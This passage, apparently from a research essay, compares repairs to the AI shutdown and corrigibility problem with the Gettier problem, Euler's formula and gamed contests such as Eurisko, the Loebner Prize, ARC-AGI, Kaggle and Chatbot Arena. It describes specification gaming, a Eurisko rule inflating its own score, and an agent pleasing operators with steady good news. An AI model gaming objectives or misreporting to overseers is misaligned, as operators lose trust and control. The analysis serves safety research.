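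Rubi Hudson returned to compensation in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025). In his scheme, the agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent an update to its goals without penalty, and it receives that amount when it accepts the update. He extends the scheme to agents that the first agent builds, a case that utility indifference had failed to handle.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi gives an agent five separate scores, in strict order of priority, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing its task. He proves guarantees for this design under formal assumptions. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary tampered-with agent will ever violate those guarantees. A score for truthfulness would penalise the agent with the steady good news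 if something could distinguish a true report from one that its operators merely believe, which ARC's reporter was supposed to do.

Repairs to the 2015 list have produced several versions of the problem that overlap but are not equivalent. Thornley's theorems are an advance because they let later researchers skip many designs that would have failed. Hudson and Nayebi use different definitions of corrigibility in their proofs, so neither proof settles whether the other's definition, or the original list, captures what an operator needs from a shutdown button.

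## Case reports from philosophy and mathematics: the definition of knowledge and Euler's formula

Researchers have worked on the shutdown problem for little more than a decade, which is too short a time to tell whether the repairs will end. Philosophers have been repairing a definition of knowledge since 1963 and haven't finished, while mathematicians finished repairing Euler's formula for solid shapes after working on it for much of the nineteenth century. Both cases are only analogies for repairing a problem statement. The critics wanted to find out what was true, and nobody paid them to satisfy a wording, so neither case is evidence of how hard a motivated solver would look for loopholes.

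### Three conditions for knowledge

Someone who guesses a coin toss correctly didn't know how the coin would land, plausibly because they had no good reason for their belief. This suggests a definition on which a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, found versions of this definition in two recent books and perhaps in Plato, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* calls the story of its long acceptance a convenient fiction.

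Gettier refuted the definition in three pages. He assumed that people can be justified in believing something false, and that they are justified in believing whatever they validly deduce from a justified belief.

In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, which he hasn't counted.

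In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. The Ford is a rental, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) agree that people in such cases lack knowledge.

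### Three repairs

The cases resemble literal solutions, because they satisfy the wording of the definition without being what its authors meant. Philosophers responded with patches.

**No false premises.** Smith reasoned from the false belief that Jones would get the job, so one repair to the definition excludes beliefs based on false ones. *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (Zagzebski, 1994) describes a doctor who diagnoses a virus because the patient has every symptom of it and very high levels of antibodies against it. An unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection. But the patient has also just caught the diagnosed virus, too recently for it to affect the symptoms or the blood test. The diagnosis and all the evidence for it are true, but the doctor doesn't know that the patient has the virus.

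**A causal connection.** In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed that the fact must help to cause the belief. This condition excludes both cases, because the new infection played no part in the diagnosis and Brown's trip played no part in Smith's reasoning. The usual counterexample is a region with three fake barn fronts for every real barn. A driver who doesn't know this happens to look at a real barn and believes it is one. The barn caused the belief in the ordinary way, but three out of four such glances there would have produced a false belief.

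**Reliability.** Another repair requires that the belief come from a method that usually produces true beliefs. Eyesight is a reliable way to spot barns on most roads but not on this one, so the repair excludes the driver only if one measures reliability locally. Zagzebski's next case is a counterexample even to the local version. Mary is almost always right when she recognises her husband in his usual chair from fifteen feet away in dim light. One evening she mistakes his brother, whom she believes to be in Australia, for her husband, who is across the room where she can't see him. Her belief that her husband is in the living room is true, and her method is reliable in that room. The reliability condition also counts the doctor's diagnosis as knowledge again, since tests like hers are nearly always right.

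### A recipe for counterexamples

Zagzebski argues that these failures have a common source. Suppose a definition says that knowledge is true belief plus some condition *X*, which makes truth likely but doesn't guarantee it. Her recipe then produces a counterexample:

1. Find a false belief that has as much of *X* as knowledge requires. One must exist, because *X* doesn't guarantee truth. Mary's belief would be false if her husband were out.
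2. Attribute the error to bad luck. If some describable feature explained all such errors, the definition could exclude that feature, and *X* would guarantee truth after all.
3. Add a piece of good luck that makes the belief true and leaves *X* as it was. Mary's husband is across the room.
4. The belief is now true and still has *X*, but it is true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge.

The philosopher John Turri describes a simpler recipe, which he takes from Richard Feldman: start with a justified false belief and deduce something true from it. Gettier's own cases work this way. The ban on false premises stops this recipe but not Zagzebski's, because hers needs no deduction.

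She also tests a repair that requires that no undiscovered evidence would undermine the belief. If this covers all possible evidence, it guarantees that the belief is true, because there is always something to discover that counts against a false one. If philosophers weaken the condition enough to allow some false beliefs, the recipe works again and produces the case of the doctor's diagnosis.

### Can a definition escape the recipe?

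Step 3 is the easiest to attack. Even if *X* permits false beliefs, making such a belief true might stop *X* from holding. Suppose *X* includes the clause "if the belief is true, the person's good evidence explains why they got it right." Mary's belief meets this clause trivially as long as it is false. Once her husband is across the room, the belief is true but her evidence doesn't explain why she got it right, so *X* no longer holds. The recipe therefore fails against this definition, even though *X* permits false beliefs. However, the clause looks contrived, and anyone defending it would have to say what "explains" means without appealing to knowledge.

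Zagzebski allows that philosophers could respond by letting *X* guarantee truth, by accepting that knowledge is largely luck and counting the cases as knowledge, or by adding a separate clause about luck. Her later *What is Knowledge?* defines knowledge as belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue. Such an act has to reach the truth through good thinking, so a belief that arises from it is guaranteed to be true.

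If justification has to guarantee truth, Mary is justified on every evening except the one when she is wrong, even though she thinks no worse on that evening. Closing the gap may also not be enough to define knowledge. Goldman's causal condition already guarantees truth, because something that isn't a fact can't cause a belief, but the barn case still counts against it. Some philosophers reply that the driver does know. The condition also has trouble with arithmetic, since numbers don't cause anything, and Goldman limited it to empirical knowledge. So if step 3 holds, Zagzebski's argument shows that a repair can't succeed unless it closes the gap, but not that closing the gap is enough. Philosophers continue to propose repairs, such as the one in *A Lewisian Modal Response to Gettier's Problem* (Gana, 2026).

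### Euler's formula and its counterexamples

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in solids with flat faces. If *V* is the number of vertices (corners), *E* the number of edges and *F* the number of faces, then *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, tells what happened next as a discussion in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in footnotes. He admits in one footnote that a pupil's account is historically false, so Lakatos partly invented the order of the arguments. But mathematicians did find the main counterexamples and try the main repairs.

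The class starts from a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in the 1810s. For a cube, it goes like this:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat, as if it were rubber. The sum is now 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each of the five squares. This adds five edges and five faces, and the sum is 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Take away the triangles one at a time, in an order that keeps the sum at 1, until a single triangle is left: 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.
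4. Put back the missing face, which makes 2.

The proof seemed to work for any solid. But in 1812–13 Simon Lhuilier described a cube with a cubical hollow inside, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. He got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, where he saw opaque crystals enclosed in translucent ones. He also described a square picture frame whose front and back each consist of four pieces that meet at the corners. It gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

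### Monsters and exceptions

*A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (Baskent, 2012) identifies three main strategies in Lakatos's account. One of them, *monster-barring*, rejects a counterexample by tightening a definition. Defenders of the formula say the hollow cube is two polyhedra, because a polyhedron is a surface and the hollow cube has two. But two tetrahedra joined along an edge make one surface with a sum of 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, so the defenders also require exactly two faces to meet at every edge. To exclude the picture frame, a French mathematician required that every point in space lie on some plane whose cross-section with the solid is a single piece, which fails for points in the frame's hole. Lakatos notes that this definition also excludes some solids without holes.

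One exasperated pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. Nobody could then refute the formula, but it would be true by definition and give no information about polyhedra. A setter who wrote "literal solutions are not allowed" into a problem statement would similarly exclude those solutions by stipulation while giving researchers little information about what counts as one.

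*Exception-barring* accepts the counterexamples as exceptions and restricts the formula to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. Lhuilier and his editor seem to have believed that their list of exceptions was complete, but the joined tetrahedra, which nobody noticed until 1832, were not on it. A more cautious version restricts the formula to convex solids, which have no dents. This is safe but excludes too much, because some dented solids also satisfy the formula. For example, a cube with a pyramid-shaped dent in one face gives 9 − 16 + 9 = 2.

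### Building the failed step into the theorem

*Lemma-incorporation* means finding the step of the proof that fails for the counterexample and making that step a condition of the theorem. The picture frame can't be stretched flat after a face is removed, so the theorem now covers only solids that can. The same condition excludes the hollow cube and the joined tetrahedra, which had to be listed one by one under exception-barring.

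The next counterexample is a small cube on top of a larger one. It passes the test but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The face around the base of the small cube is a ring, and one diagonal drawn across a ring doesn't split it in two, so step 2 of the proof fails. The theorem gains another condition, that any diagonal must cut its face in two.

Then a pupil brings a cylinder. It has three faces, two circular edges and no vertices, so the sum is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. It stretches flat if one removes the bottom. It also meets the condition that every diagonal cuts its face in two, because a solid without vertices has no diagonals. In the same way, an agent that does nothing meets the condition that it never resists being switched off. Another pupil wants to add that each face must have at least one diagonal. Read literally, this excludes the tetrahedron, because triangles have no diagonals, even though the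 formula holds for it.

By now the pupils disagree about where this will lead. One fears an endless series of longer and clumsier theorems, and Lakatos mentions that the definition of an ordinary polyhedron in the 1962 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* takes up 45 lines. Another thinks the counterexamples may run out, but that nobody will know when they have. A third asks whether the shrinking range of solids the theorem covers will converge at all, and whether it might shrink to nothing.

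### Counting holes

Mathematicians solved the problem when they stopped defending the number 2 and asked what the sum is for every solid. Two separate blocks with a sum of 2 each have a total of 4. When they are glued together face to face, the edges and vertices around the join merge in equal numbers, which doesn't change the sum, but two faces disappear, which lowers it to 2. If the blocks are C-shaped and meet at both ends, they form the picture frame. Four faces disappear, and the sum is 0. Gluing on another C-shaped block at both ends adds 2 and removes 4, so every new hole lowers the sum by 2.

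Topologists, who study properties that survive stretching and bending, eventually gave "hole" an exact meaning. The number of holes *g* is the largest number of separate closed cuts that one can make in a surface without it falling apart. Any closed cut on a sphere separates a piece, so *g* = 0, while the surface of the frame survives one cut but not two. For every closed, connected surface with two sides,

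*V* − *E* + *F* = 2 − 2*g*,

provided that no face is a ring. An extra edge cuts a ring open without adding a face, so each ring-shaped face raises the sum by 1.

| Solid | *V* − *E* + *F* | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 | No holes: 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hollow | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | Two separate surfaces: 2 + 2 |
| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | One hole: 2 − 2 |
| Small cube on a larger one | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | No holes, one ring-shaped face: 2 + 1 |
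| Picture frame with an undivided front and back | 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 | One hole, two ring-shaped faces: 2 − 2 + 2 |

The undivided frame breaks two of the earlier conditions and still satisfies Euler's original formula. This follows from the general formula, but it would look like a coincidence to someone who had only a list of exceptions.

The history was less tidy than the classroom version. Lhuilier had guessed a formula much like the general one by counting cavities, tunnels and rings. It failed when a cavity had a hole of its own. It also failed when tunnels branched, because nobody could say how many there were. Mathematicians took decades to replace counting tunnels with counting cuts. So a well-organised list of exceptions can be the start of a new concept.

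Not all good definitions come from counterexamples. The blog post *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes Lakatos's principle that counterexamples turn into new examples, but says this method doesn't describe the blog's own discussions about how to define a generalised smooth space.

### Why only one of the runs ended

Both fields ended up with a recipe for endless counterexamples. Anyone can make a new solid that violates Euler's original formula by gluing on more blocks, but the same procedure also gives the value of V − E + F for that solid. Zagzebski's recipe shows only that the latest definition of knowledge has failed. The mathematicians had found one concept that explained the counterexamples, while most repairs to the definition of knowledge left the same gap between *X* and truth. The hidden messages that kept returning in repaired ELK proposals look more like the philosophers'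 case.

The counterexamples to the definition of knowledge have luck in common, but luck is hard to use in repairing the definition. One can count the holes in a surface without knowing *V* − *E* + *F*, whereas deciding whether Mary was right by luck takes much the same judgement as deciding whether she knew. A setter who patches a problem statement with a word such as "genuinely" or "meaningfully" has the same difficulty.

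If, after a few rounds, a setter can write down a recipe for new literal solutions, another patch of the same kind is probably a waste of time. The recipe may show what the solutions have in common, which the setter can then try to test for directly. Solvers can use the recipe too, which makes convergence less likely, whereas a gap that nobody knows how to exploit may do no harm for years.

The mathematicians were also free to change what their theorem was about, which a setter is not. One of Lakatos's pupils argues that Euler's formula was true of the solids Euler had in mind, and that the critics refuted it by stretching the word "polyhedron". By the end, flat faces and straight edges no longer mattered, and a theory of solids had become a theory of surfaces. That was a success for people who wanted to understand shapes. A laboratory that asks for a useful agent it can switch off may get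 back an elegant theorem about a more general property, and it still has to find out whether an agent with that property will let itself be switched off.

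## Observation: human researchers in prize contests and benchmarks

People who enter a contest want to win it and know in advance how the organisers will pick the winner, whereas Lakatos's mathematicians wanted to find out what was true. Contests are therefore a better place to look for researchers who aim at the wording of a target and neglect what the setter wanted. Much of the evidence dates from before 2025, when people wrote most contest entries without much help from AI.

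### Eurisko's two fleets

Eurisko, the program that used warships as fuel tenders, competed in the game Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. According to Lenat, in *Nature of Heuristics III*, the designers had modelled the game on a computer and concluded that a fleet of about 20 huge ships was best. Most entrants in the 1981 tournament brought similar fleets.

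Eurisko instead settled on a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle the fleet lost 50 ships while the opponent lost 19 of 20. It also had one tiny ship that no normal enemy could hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the fight would start again. The last opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

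Some of the program's other discoveries made sense only under the game's rules. A hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat called such discoveries loopholes, and wrote that he wanted to win the tournament, not to advance naval warfare. He gave himself 60% of the credit because he went through the program's results about every 12 hours of running time and removed bad ideas. The case is therefore evidence about a human researcher as well as a program.

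Doug Housman, who ran some of the tournaments, drafted patches after the first season. The table lists some of the patches from his *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982).

| What players did under the old rules | Proposed patch |
|---|---|
| Fired missiles that weighed nothing and never ran out | Each turret holds 30 missiles, and any more take up weight |
| Built ships that were statistically impossible to hit | A roll of 12 always hits a fighter |
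| Bought a battery of weapons just to absorb damage | One hit eliminates a battery of turrets |
| Repaired damaged ships very quickly | No repairs |
| Used robot pilots to get round a limit on pilots | A more specific ban on robots |

Human players were looking for loopholes too. Housman wrote that many of them tried the robot pilots, and a less extreme version of Eurisko's fleet took second place in 1981. Before anyone had adopted one patch, a reader of the draft noticed that its new rule on formations might let a player hide a huge warship between two fighters.

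Eurisko won again in 1982. A commenter on Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the source of the white vase example, cited Eurisko as a real case of the nearest unblocked strategy. That description fits the warships that served as tenders fairly well, but not the fleet as a whole. Most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour, nearly the reverse of the year before. The program had kept some general lessons, such as choosing designs that were almost but not quite extreme. In the cube, the second winning fleet was far from the cells the organisers had forbidden. A setter who checks only for strategies similar to the last failure could miss those found by a solver who has learned to search the whole rulebook.

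The organisers planned further changes for 1983, and Lenat wrote that he looked forward to them. But he later told the journalist George Johnson that they had asked him not to come back and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that Eurisko retired undefeated. The repairs stopped because the solver left, so nobody found out whether the rules had become sound. Many of the details come from Lenat alone, and players have since disputed some of them, but Housman's draft confirms that slow armoured ships and missiles won and that some ships were impossible to hit.

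### Whimsical conversation

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 1991 Hugh Loebner began funding an annual prize based on the test. The prize committee knew that no program could pass, so it let each entrant choose a single topic of conversation and required the judges to avoid "trickery or guile".

Joseph Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation" as his topic. His program mostly repeated the judges' words back to them, a technique from the 1960s, and often produced nonsense. Nonsense can pass for whimsy, and five of the ten judges took the program for a person. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) describes asking Weintraub how he would have unmasked the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it, and asking the same question several times. Both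 methods broke the rules for judges. Shieber, who had been a referee, thought Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win.

Shieber objected to the contest itself. He thought it rewarded superficial tricks for fooling judges, such as random typing errors, and did nothing for the study of intelligence. He compared it to an imaginary prize for human-powered flight, set up in 1492 and awarded every year. The first winner has springs on his shoes, and since a year is too short to invent the wing, everyone else builds bigger springs. In December 1992 Weintraub won the real contest again with the same strategy, this time under the topic "men vs. women".

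Loebner required the committee to award a prize at every contest. Since no true solution was in reach, this rule guaranteed that a literal one would win, as in the earlier calculation of selection without intent. In 1995 the organisers dropped the limits on conversation, which removed Weintraub's loophole. Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 winner, then wrote an article titled "How to pass the Turing test by cheating", according to *The problem with the Loebner Prize*.

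Loebner writes in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test, which nobody had formally tried before. A program that exposes a weakness in the test is a useful counterexample for that purpose. Shieber instead judged the contest by its official aim of furthering the scientific understanding of complex human behaviour. Whether Weintraub's program was a literal solution therefore depends on which purpose one uses.

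A prize doesn't have to work this way. In 1959 the engineer Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered machine to fly a half-mile figure of eight, a course no one could have completed using springs. A team won the prize in 1977 with the Gossamer Condor. Shieber thought the prize worked because its purpose was clear and the task was just beyond the technology of the time. For artificial intelligence, he preferred that a committee give occasional awards at its discretion, somewhat like the way the ELK contest was judged.

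Most AI researchers ignored the Loebner Prize, so its winners are weak evidence of how professionals behave. Shieber gave a better example, the Message Understanding Conferences, where research teams competed at processing text. Over several conferences, the teams shifted from sophisticated language processing towards spotting keywords and filling in templates, because these methods did better on the narrow task.

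### Three versions of ARC-AGI

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center). The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

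The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by brute force. A brute-force program has a list of simple operations, such as rotating a grid or changing a colour, and tries combinations until one fits the examples. With 100 operations there are a million sequences of three steps, which a computer can search quickly. Chollet and colleagues (2024) reported in *ARC Prize 2024* that the entries in that competition had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, all using some kind of brute-force search. They concluded that many of the puzzles carried little information about general intelligence, so by the setter's own account these were literal solutions.

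The second version appeared in March 2025. Its designers removed puzzles that brute force could solve and added ones that combine several rules. A puzzle that needs ten steps, each chosen from 100 operations, has 10²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. The designers also checked that at least two members of the public could solve each puzzle.

The third version, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. A system has to explore each game, infer its goal and plan its moves without instructions (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). People could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

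| Version | An early score | A later score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | About 20%, best competition entry, 2020 | 87.5%, OpenAI's o3 with a great deal of computing, December 2024 |
| 2 (March 2025) | 3%, o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| 3 (March 2026) | 0.43%, GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 70.3% or 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |

The first version lasted about five years, the second about twenty months and the third about eight months. The May 2026 score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the perfect score, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the other two figures for that model. Entrants in the public competition, whose programs had to run offline, also caught up. Their best score on the second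 version rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

The shrinking intervals are poor evidence of gaming, because AI systems improved at almost everything during those years. How the systems got their scores is better evidence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that worked out each game's mechanics as a compact set of logical rules and needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. That is close to what ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to detect.

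Systems also show signs of adapting to the format. In December 2025 ARC Prize noted that Google's Gemini 3 had matched the numbers in a puzzle to the right colours without being told which number stood for which colour. It had probably seen many such puzzles in training. A system can learn a format this way even if nobody at the company meant to train it for the test.

### One model with two scores

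The two results for GPT-6.2 Astra on the third version come from running the same model with different software. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, showed a similar gap in September 2026, scoring 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

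The dispute began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the test should let an agent remember what it has done. The organisers replied that they use the same setup for everyone, without settings from any one provider, for fair comparison.

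Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so it would be odd to call the higher score a loophole. The two sides disagree about the benchmark's purpose. Someone who wants to compare models under equal conditions should use the standard setup, while someone who wants to know what a customer's system can do should probably allow the memory. A setter who hasn't decided between these purposes can't say whether 100% is a true solution. Even the higher score may show less than people infer from it. OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score, but the benchmark's creators said they were not making that claim, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

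### Keeping the test out of reach

Lenat's program Eurisko gave each of its rules a score for usefulness. One rule's score quickly rose almost to the maximum because the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat found this kind of cheating very hard to prevent, because the rules could change any safeguard he wrote. He finally moved a small part of the code to where the rest of the program could not modify it.

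A *held-out test* is a similar method, in which the organisers keep some of the questions secret and use them to score the entries. On Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the hidden data. Their scores on another part, which they don't see until the end, decide who wins.

The second part matters because even scores can leak information about the answers. Suppose the first part has 10,000 yes-or-no questions. An entrant submits 1,000 sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. The vote will get about 57% right on the first part, although the entrant knows nothing about the subject, and about 50% on the second. Blum and Hardt described this attack in *The Ladder* (2015).

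*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the visible scores with the final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. If entrants had fitted their programs to the visible scores, their results should have dropped on the final data. The study found little evidence of this, and the main exceptions were competitions with small or unusual test sets. Because the study covers so many ordinary competitions, it is better evidence of how common this kind of gaming was than a famous story such as Eurisko's.

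In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to collect new photographs for ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition at the time, which researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but the ranking of the programs stayed nearly the same, and gains on the old test corresponded to even larger gains on the new one. If researchers had mainly been exploiting quirks of the old test, the newer programs should have lost their lead, so the drop probably came from slightly harder pictures.

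Honest reuse does so little damage partly because the likely measurement error grows slowly with the number of programs tested. With 10,000 test questions, the measured accuracy of one program is within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy with 95% probability. For 1,000 programs chosen without looking at the scores, all of the measurements are within 2.3 points with the same probability. Looking at the scores can make the errors much larger, as the random answers show, but the entrants in these studies seem to have used the scores mostly to find programs that really were better.

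These results are encouraging for a setter whose purpose resembles Kaggle's. A company that wants accurate predictions for new customers can test entries on customers whose data the solvers haven't seen, and an entry that does well has done nearly what the company wanted. But a held-out test only stops solvers from fitting particular questions, and doesn't close a gap between test and purpose that all of the questions share. The first version of ARC-AGI had hidden puzzles from the beginning, and brute force still solved many of them. In the laboratory's case, secret office tasks would catch an agent that had memorised the published ones, but the agent that keeps its operators content with steady good news would do well on any number of new tasks.

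### Choosing which score to publish

On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the votes produce a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could game this ranking by testing many private versions of a model and publishing only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

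Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that chance moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest-scoring one will then score about 20 points too high on average. A second round of votes on the chosen version would remove this advantage, as Kaggle's final data does, but it would not remove the effect of choosing versions for a style that voters like. Meta's announcement gave the ranking of an experimental chat version that differed from the model people could download.

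The 2019 and 2025 results are compatible. Kaggle entrants could try as many ideas as they liked, but the organisers chose the data for the final score. On Chatbot Arena, a company could choose which of its scores became public. Someone who posts an alignment problem and sees only each solver's best result is in the weaker position, Chatbot Arena's, especially if AI agents can produce thousands of attempts overnight.

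### Intent and the missing comparison

Contest results rarely show what an entrant was trying to do. Lenat wrote that he wanted to win, and Hutchens's title leaves little doubt about his aim. The people who wrote brute-force programs for the 2020 competition may have thought that search was a promising route to intelligence, or may only have wanted the prize. Their scores would be the same either way. An entrant's motive makes little difference to a setter who has to reject the result, but it affects the remedy, since an entrant who shares the setter's purpose might change course after a conversation.

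A change to a problem statement can also change who works on it. Under different rules, some Loebner Prize entrants might not have entered, and the AI researchers who ignored it might have. A comparison of two contests is therefore partly a comparison of two groups of people, which makes it hard to know what the same people would have done under another wording.

Housman came closest to a proper test when he tried his patches in consolation rounds, for players already at the tournament. He reported that their ship designs became more varied, but he gave no figures, and players who have just lost have reason to try something new even without a patch.

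## Observation: AI systems solving formally stated mathematics problems

Formal mathematics is much better documented than Housman's wargame tournaments. Mathematicians, hobbyists and AI companies have written thousands of problems in a language that a computer can check, and AI systems attempt them by the hundred. When a proof satisfies the wording of a problem but not its intended meaning, someone usually corrects the wording in a public file that shows both the old and new text.

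The problem setters also have two advantages over someone who writes an alignment problem. They use a program to decide whether to accept a solution, and they can often look up a problem's intended meaning in the literature.

### What a checked proof settles

ARC checked the counterexample to its conjecture in Lean, a language in which a problem is a theorem without its proof. The writer puts the word "sorry" where the proof should go, and the solver replaces it with a proof. A program called the *kernel* then checks every step against Lean's rules. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no bugs, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, and nobody needs to understand the argument to be sure of that.

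The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction gives 0 whenever the result would be negative, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this can easily write a *misformalization*, a formal statement that doesn't match the intended meaning of the informal problem. A proof of that statement may be a literal solution even if the kernel accepts it.

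Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof leave more room for this. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of problems in Lean, gives the example of 1/2 × 2. If the writer hasn't specified the kind of number, a solver can answer 1 by using fractions, or 0 by using natural numbers, where Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0. The collection now specifies the kind of number in advance. But a solver could still answer a question about the smallest number with some property by giving "the smallest number with that property". Lean can confirm that this is correct, so a person has to judge whether the answer is informative.

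### 291 repairs

The collection has been open to outside contributors since May 2025 and contains 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are research problems that mathematicians have solved. The remaining 2,994 are simpler supporting statements, many of which test whether a definition behaves as it should.

Contributors have repaired 291 misformalizations, which the paper sorts into three levels by where the mistake arose. At the translation level, the informal text is accurate and explicit but was written incorrectly in Lean. At the underspecified level, the text is accurate but omits something experts take for granted. At the source level, the text itself doesn't match what was intended.

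| Level | Type of error | Repairs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | 3.1% | A misplaced bracket |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | 35.4% | Forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | 48.1% | Leaving out a condition that is in the source |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 | 7.9% | A source that means "for all large enough *N*" but doesn't say so |
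| Source | Reporting | 15 | 5.2% | A "≤" that a later publication dropped |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 | 0.3% | A missing upper bound |

Many of the errors are tiny. One definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required an odd coefficient for every power of *x*. In *x*² + *x* + 1, for example, the coefficients of *x*³ and all higher powers are 0, which is even. No polynomial could meet the definition. The fix was to check coefficients only up to the highest power that occurs.

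One omitted word made Erdős problem 128 trivial as written. The problem concerns a network of *n* points in which every part containing at least half of the points has more than *n*²/50 connections, and asks whether such a network must contain a triangle. The source wrote "subgraph" instead of "induced subgraph", which is a subgraph that keeps every connection between the chosen points. Without the word "induced", someone can choose half of the points and discard all the connections between them, so no network meets the condition and the claim is vacuously true.

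About 87% of the repairs fixed translation errors, which a careful reader can find by comparing the formal statement with its source. Translation errors probably make up a smaller share of all errors, because mistakes in the source are harder to notice. Their share is also unlikely to be as high in alignment. Erdős's questions were already fairly precise before anyone wrote them in Lean, but an informal account of what makes an AI system safe usually isn't, so more of the errors would be in the source.

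### Proof attempts as a test of the wording

Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution, and contributors add small tests of their definitions. For a definition of prime numbers, such tests might prove that 7 is prime and 9 is not. DeepMind's proof-finding system AlphaProof also regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in the collection. When it succeeds, people inspect the result, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that they mostly find misformalizations.

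Erdős problem 918 is to find a certain infinite network in which every part of a given size needs at most a certain number of colours. The words "at most" appear in only one of Erdős's two papers on the problem, and a draft of the formal statement required the exact number. Commenters on a website found a trivial solution to one reading of the draft, and AlphaProof found a trivial solution to another reading. These solutions settled which paper had the right wording. Correcting a statement in this way is close to counterexample-guided synthesis, except that a person rather than a formal specification decides whether a proof exposes a fault.

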